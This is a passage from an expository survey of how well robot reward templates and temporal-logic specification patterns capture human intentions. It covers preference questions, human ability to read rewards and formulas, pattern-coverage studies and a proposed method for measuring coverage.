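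People also found the questions easier to answer when the robot named a feature, though they didn't clearly prefer such questions. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. A related problem appeared in the simulations, where naming one neglected feature helped at first, but the results got worse after more questions. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others.

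The robot can also sort features into the three groups incorrectly. When it placed a well-taught feature among the neglected ones, it discarded a good estimate and had to learn it again from the answers. The study with people avoided this problem because the team gave the robot the correct groups.

Both systems need a list of candidate features, so they mostly repair translation error. If nobody listed the distance to the colleague, the robot cannot measure how much that distance varies or ask about it. Even a listed feature can be lost, because GPT-5.2 first removes those it classifies as irrelevant. Its instructions are to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to remove it when in doubt. A filter like that would probably keep "distance from the laptop" and remove a feature that matters only because of one office worker's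 unusual dislike.

### A question the robot would not ask

These systems also choose questions in a way that excludes some that could expose a missing feature. Suppose two trips have the same value for every feature on the list, but only one passes the colleague. Their total rewards are equal under any weights, so the robot predicts a 50–50 choice and, by its own calculation, the answer would provide no information about the weights. A method that always picks the question with the most expected information will therefore never show this pair.

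But if the office worker picks the trip that avoids the colleague ten times out of ten, the template gives that result a probability of about one in a thousand, and no change to the weights can raise it. If the order of the two trips was varied to rule out a habit of picking the first one, this would be strong evidence that the template lacks a feature or a way of combining features.

A designer could therefore reserve a few questions for pairs that the template cannot tell apart but that look different on video. The right pairs are hard to find because most visible differences, such as the colour of the carpet, won't matter to anyone. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* uses pairwise comparisons for a similar purpose with text.

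### Whether people can read a reward

A more direct approach is to show people the finished reward function and ask whether it is right. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise understand two kinds of objective. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward function was a table of scores for taking an action while a fact is true. The tasks involved a robot with a suitcase, blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged.

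Fifteen people saw an objective and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, compared with 33% for random guessing. Another 15 people watched a video and tried to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. Only 18% of their goals and 47% of their reward functions were correct.

The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only for part of the video. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show when facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right.

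Participants included too much more often than they left too much out, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This is only mildly reassuring about omissions, because each task gave participants a list of six or seven facts to choose from. They could forget to select a fact, but they never had to notice that one was missing from the list.

People do much worse at checking formal rules. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express times and measurements. Each person checked 30 sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, they decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

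On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half the sets of rules were valid, so someone who approved every one would have averaged about 50%. People tended to approve, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Wrongly approving rules is the error that matters most for finding omissions, because a set of rules that allows a losing plan is missing some condition needed to prevent it.

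Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a designer could learn little by asking how sure they were. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues presented rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such logic easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

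*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew some LTL. They often misunderstood operators such as "eventually" and "until" when translating English into formulas, but tended to do well when translating formulas into English. So for people with training, reading a formula seems easier than writing one. But understanding each line may still be much easier than working out what all the lines together would allow.

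### Translating the reward back into words

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses a language model to explain LTL formulas so that experts in a field can check them without training in logic. It also checks automatically that a formula can be satisfied and isn't trivially true. A formula that omits the laptop passes both checks, so the reader still has to find the omission.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model match each part of the original request to a part of the formula. This could expose some omissions almost mechanically, because a phrase with no counterpart stands out. For the coffee request, the result might look like this:

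| Part of the request | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| Put the cup on my desk | *eventually (cup on desk)* |
| Keep it away from the laptop | *always (not over the laptop)* |
| Knock before entering any room | *(not enter) until knock*, repeated for each room |
| Carry it carefully | None |
| Come back later if my guest is upset | None |

The table is only as reliable as the model that fills it in. That model might match "carefully" to the laptop rule just to fill the fourth row. A fairer test would be to show a second model only the formula, have it describe the formula in English, and compare that description with the request, since the second model can't reuse wording it hasn't seen.

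Neither check can find a requirement the person never stated, such as not spilling the coffee. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) partly allows for this by asking for feedback on the meaning of the complete specification and accepting that the original request may itself need revision. The office worker could then add that the coffee must not be spilled, if they thought of it.

The wording of the question probably affects whether people notice that something is missing. "Is this what you want?" encourages the approval that Siu and colleagues observed. "What could the robot do that follows all these rules and would still annoy you?" prompts the person to look for a fault, although they still have to imagine it.

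Showing people example behaviour removes some of that work. STL Debugger, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), lets people write a formula, see examples of what it means and revise it if they intended something else. The team found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous driving situations, even though they had a background in logic. In the kitchen and office example, a picture of the robot going to the office first would have made the formula's fault obvious. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) similarly starts from traffic rules that people write for a robot and refines them through further interaction.

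Watching behaviour can also reveal wishes people hadn't put into words, as the duck walk did for the person training Eureka's humanoid. But people who see that something is wrong may not know what is missing from the reward. Participants in *Robots That Know What to Ask* often guessed wrongly, even though the team reminded them of all four aims.

The examples also need to include the fault. A robot trained on an incomplete reward may behave well on most trips, so it makes sense to find and show people trips that earn a high reward and differ as much as possible from one another. Even then, people can object only to what the simulator draws. If it draws the coffee as a solid block inside the cup, no trip will show a spill.

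## Measuring how many intentions a template covers

Someone choosing a template for many users needs to know its coverage, which is the share of a stated collection of intentions that it can express. This figure depends heavily on where the collection comes from. Yu, Hua and Julien gathered more than 50,000 rules from the online service If This Then That (IFTTT) to learn what people expect of their devices. Users of the service link a trigger to an action, for example "if it rains, send me a message". They can't save a rule in any other form, so the trigger-action template covers 100% of the collection. For the figure to mean much, researchers have to gather the intentions independently of the template.

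### Three counts near 92%

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett surveyed the formal requirements that engineers use to check software and hardware designs in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). They had a catalogue of eight patterns, such as "this never happens", "this is always true" and "whenever this happens, that follows". Each pattern can apply to a whole run or to part of one, such as the stretch between two events. A typical requirement is that if a server asks to register, it will eventually be registered. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects, and 511 of them (92%) matched a pattern. The three patterns quoted accounted for about 80% of the sample.

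Menghi and colleagues counted 1,154 of 1,251 specifications as covered by their robot-mission patterns, which is also 92%. Nearly all the specifications came from examples written for Spectra, a tool for developing robot software. The other 97 were mostly complex formulas, whatever their subject. The team could have rewritten 69 of them using the patterns, but counted them as failures because they had been written in a more complex form. Another 26 were complex formulas that referred to the past, and the last two came from earlier research. Counting the 69 as covered would raise the figure to 98%, so in this respect 92% understates what the patterns can express.

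In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) started with goals that people had made up. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, then invented a single-player game with a scoring system. Many of the games involved throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks. In one, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers translated each game's description by hand into a program that scores a recording of someone playing.

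All 98 games in the final collection have a program, but the team had already removed six that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. One of the complex games referred to the simulator's controls, and the other contained several games or levels. If all eight count as failures, the language covered 98 of 106 games, which is again 92%.

### What the researchers accepted as a match

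These figures probably overstate coverage, partly because the researchers changed the templates while counting. Dwyer and colleagues found 49 specifications that fitted none of their existing patterns exactly, added notes on how to adjust the patterns, and counted all 49 as matches. Without those 49, the figure falls to 462 of 555, or 83%. They also found about ten specifications that were clearly wrong, and counted each as a match if they could tell what its writer meant and a pattern could express it.

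Menghi and colleagues made larger changes. Of the 1,216 specifications from Spectra, only 424 matched the original catalogue.

| How the specification fared | Share of 1,216 |
|---|---|
| It matched an original pattern or a simple combination of them | 35% |
| It described only the starting state and matched no pattern, but still counted as covered | 10% |
| It matched a variant that the team then added | 36% |
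| It matched after the team reformulated it without references to the past | 11% |
| It did not match | 8% |

Davidson and colleagues began with an existing language for planning problems and extended it when a game needed something the language lacked. This is a sensible way to build a language, but a designer who can add something for every failure can cover every example in a fixed collection, so measuring coverage requires new examples. The team held back 20 of the 98 games for one test, but that test concerned their system for generating new games, and they had already used all 98 to develop the language.

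Most of the specifications in the first two studies were also written in logic before the researchers collected them, so intentions that were hard to formalize had probably already been left out. Menghi and colleagues looked at 436 requirements in ordinary language and found that their patterns could express 370, or 85%. Even that figure may be high, because almost all of these requirements came from files that engineers had written for a formal tool. The team also devised five missions with two robotics companies, and the patterns could express all five. One mission was a coffee delivery in a university building, but its description covered only making the coffee and taking it to an employee. It didn't specify how to carry the cup or when to stay out of a room.

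One robot application, with 159 requirements, accounted for 47 of the 66 failures. The patterns could express every requirement in only six of the 11 Spectra applications, and the largest of those six had 32 requirements. Expressing every requirement matters because a robot usually has to satisfy several conditions at once. If each condition has an independent 92% chance of being expressible, a request with five conditions has only a 66% chance of being fully expressible.

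Davidson and colleagues excluded games that required too much subjectivity or interpretation, which removed some of the intentions that are hardest to express. A request to play "gracefully" would probably have been excluded. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program. Their instructions also required every game to have a scoring system, so the participants had already partly turned their goals into numbers.

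### Whether the translations were right

A formula written in a template can fail to capture the intention it was written for. Davidson and colleagues checked their translations of games into programs by asking participants to play the games they had invented and running each program on its inventor's recorded actions. Of the 98 players, 86 satisfied at least one part of their program and 56 satisfied every part. Players satisfied 226 of the programs' 249 parts. Of the other 23 parts, 11 were very difficult to achieve and 12 used rare conditions that the checking software couldn't detect.

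Some of the 42 players who fell short may have missed their throws, and the team offered no reward for playing well, so these failures don't necessarily point to bad translations. The 56 successes don't prove that the translations were right, because a program can leave out part of what a player meant and still accept that player's throws. If a player meant "throw the ball into the bin while standing on the rug" and the program left out the rug, it would also accept throws from anywhere else in the room. Davidson and colleagues accept that they may have captured only some of what people meant, without clear evidence of which parts they missed.

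Menghi and colleagues had two members of the team translate each ordinary-language requirement separately:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| At least one translator thought the patterns could not express it | 66 |
| At least one translator found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Both found it clear but chose different patterns | 156 |
| Both found it clear and chose the same patterns | 112 |

Even when both translators thought a requirement was clear and expressible, they agreed on the patterns only 42% of the time. Different patterns can sometimes permit the same behaviour, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. Still, the 85% figure measures how often translators could find some formula, and it is much weaker evidence that they found the right one.

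Both translators were also experts who had helped design the catalogue. *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* raises a similar concern about studies in the car industry. Those studies found the patterns expressive enough, but formal methods specialists did all the translating instead of the engineers who were supposed to use the patterns.

### People fit their requests to the template

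Dwyer and colleagues surveyed 555 specifications. They, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of these, 165 before the pattern catalogue existed and 139 afterwards. All 139 of the later ones matched a pattern.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. According to the paper, the group wrote more than half of the survey's 44 unmatched specifications, so at least 23 of the group's earlier 165 failed to match, or about 14%. At that rate, about 19 of the later 139 would have failed too.

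Most likely, people who know a template start to phrase their requests in its terms. The later specifications may also have come from different kinds of project, which would explain some of the change. The catalogue seems to have helped people write more complicated requests of the kinds the template could express, though they stopped writing those it couldn't. Five percent of the earlier specifications applied to part of a run, compared with 33% of the later ones, and patterns involving chains of events appeared only after the catalogue did.

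Leaving out the later group lowers coverage to 372 of 416, or 89%. If the 49 new variants also count as failures, coverage is between 78% and 89%, depending on how many of them the later group wrote. The team's *Survey Data* (1998) keeps the earlier and later specifications in separate files so other researchers can compare them. The files contain only finished specifications, so they don't show what people wanted to write but gave up on.

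The same thing could easily happen with robots. An office worker who learns that a robot ignores "carefully" will probably stop using the word. The robot's logs would then contain fewer requests that its template can't express, even though the worker still wants their coffee carried carefully.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A collection can also give some idea of what it lacks. Davidson and colleagues split their programs into structures, each consisting of a condition and a word about time, such as "at some moment, the player is holding an object". They found 126 different structures, half of which (63) occurred only once. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, the other repeated structures 40.5%, and those that occurred once about 12%.

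The Good–Turing rule, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, uses that last share to estimate the chance that the next structure will be new:

$$P(\text{next structure is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \approx 0.12$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of structures seen exactly once, 63, and *N* is the total number of occurrences, which must be about 525. The rule works because if we remove one occurrence at random, there is about a 12% chance that its structure appears nowhere else in the collection. That occurrence would then be new to someone who had seen only the rest.

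Davidson and colleagues do not make this calculation. It assumes that the next structure comes from the same kind of person, in the same room and under the same instructions, and that occurrences are independent. Independence is doubtful because one player with an unusual idea may introduce several new structures at once. If it does hold, a typical game with five or six structures has about an even chance of containing at least one new structure.

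The language builds structures from smaller parts and could express many new ones without any change, so a new structure isn't necessarily a gap in the template. The share of structures the language can't express is therefore probably below 12% for games like those in the collection. The estimate doesn't apply to games like the eight the team left out as too unclear or complex.

### What people want from a smart home

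Home automation provides collections that are closer to everyday wishes. Ur and colleagues surveyed people about what they would like their homes to do. Brown University (2014) reported that 78% of responses fitted a single trigger and a single action, while another 22% needed several triggers or actions. These percentages seem to describe only the responses that required programming, because they add up to 100% and, according to the same summary, only a majority of the activities people wanted required it.

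If 60 out of 100 wishes required programming, single rules would cover about 47 of the 100. Counting the other 40 against the rules may be too harsh, since some may have needed only a remote control, but a wish should stay in the total even if it doesn't suit the method under study. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* describes the finding more carefully, saying that the trigger-action format could express all the behaviours that required programming. It also found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently and made errors when writing them, so a person's rule may still fail to capture a wish that the format can express.

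In *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them*, Mattioli and Paternò (2023) came closer to collecting the wishes first. They gave 34 students a week to list automations they would find useful. The students described each one in ordinary language before putting it into a table of events, conditions and actions, and could add their own operators if the table lacked something.

Of the 204 automations, 50 didn't fit a standard rule, even though such a rule could have several triggers and actions. Coverage was about 75%. The examples below are shortened. The group counts add up to 53, so some automations probably fell into more than one group.

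| What the standard rule lacked | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact timing in the trigger | 19 | Nobody has opened the windows in the last 24 hours |
| Implied timing in the trigger | 10 | The refrigerator remains open |
| Timing in the action | 8 | Send a message, then turn off the television five minutes later |
| Branches, brackets or counters | 6 | Release pet food if the bowl has done so fewer than three times today |
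| One rule leading to another | 7 | Turn up the heating, then check whether the air is too dry |
| Groups of devices or services | 3 | All the children's devices |

These are mostly structure gaps, and a reward machine with access to a clock could handle many of them. One participant wanted the stove to turn itself off only if they had forgotten it, not every time they left the kitchen. A timer would approximate this reasonably well, although someone would have to decide how many minutes count as forgetting.

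The true figure for everything people want from their homes is probably lower than 75%. Before making their lists, the students had learned about triggers and actions and had seen examples of common automations. They could assume that any device they needed was available, including some not yet on sale, so the study was unlikely to find vocabulary gaps. Only four descriptions were vague, such as making the water "very cold", and this may be because people who have just learned what a rule looks like leave out wishes they can't state precisely. The students also had similar backgrounds, and a household with small children or an elderly relative might want different things.

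Research in people's homes supports this. *iThem Poster Abstract* (2024) cites Brich and colleagues' interviews with families, which found that simple trigger-action rules weren't enough for complex real-life situations. The abstract gives the example of lighting that should stay off while somebody is asleep.

### A sounder test

A better test would settle the template before the count began and not change it until the count was finished. If researchers then revised the template to fill the gaps they found, they would have to measure the new version on a fresh collection.

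The researchers would collect wishes from people who hadn't seen the template. Participants could keep a diary for a week, as the students did, but without a lesson on rules, a list of devices or a request for a scoring system. The researchers should also record complaints about existing machines, which can reveal unstated wishes such as not spilling the coffee. Recruiting more people would usually help more than asking each person for more wishes, because one person's wishes tend to be similar.

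At least two translators, working independently, would then try to express each wish in the template. They shouldn't have designed the template or have any stake in the result, and they should be free to answer that it can't express the wish, as long as they explain why. One translator's failure doesn't prove that a wish is inexpressible. In a small, fully known environment, the linear program of Abel and colleagues could determine whether it is, if the person whose wish it is can say which policies are acceptable.

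The researchers would next check each translation with the person who made the wish. They would show the person pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and compare the answers with the reward's ranking. Some pairs should include behaviour that satisfies the translation in an unexpected way, like the robot that visits the office before the kitchen and then goes back. If the person agrees with the reward on all 20 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Important wishes would therefore need more pairs, or pairs chosen to expose likely mistakes.

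A simple count also treats all wishes as equally important. The researchers could ask how bad it would be if the machine ignored each one, and calculate

$$C = \frac{\sum_i s_i e_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where *e* is 1 if the template can express the wish and 0 if not, and *s* is how much is at stake. Suppose a template covers 92 wishes out of 100, and ignoring any of those would be a nuisance with a cost of 1. Seven of the other eight are also nuisances, but the last is to turn off a forgotten stove, with a cost of 100. Weighted coverage is then 92 out of 199, or 46%. People may exaggerate the importance of their own wishes, so it makes sense to publish the unweighted figure as well.

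Finally, the report should separate the four losses, because a single percentage gives a designer little idea of what to repair.

| Loss | What the researchers would observe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary gap | Translators succeed once they can add a new symbol | "When I'm unwell", in a home with no health sensor |
| Structure gap | Translators have all the symbols but need a new way to combine them | "If nobody has opened the windows for 24 hours" |
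| Aggregation gap | The person's ranking depends on how often something happens, and no score for single runs can match it | "Call for help as fast as possible, with false alarms on at most 10% of nights" |
| Translation error | The person rejects one translator's version but accepts another's | A rule that turns off the stove whenever the cook leaves the kitchen |

The first three losses lower the template's coverage. Translation errors don't, but they lower the share of wishes that reach the machine correctly, which matters more to users. Researchers could also apply the Good–Turing rule to the missing symbols. If most of them came up only once, the next group of people would probably need symbols that nobody has thought of yet.
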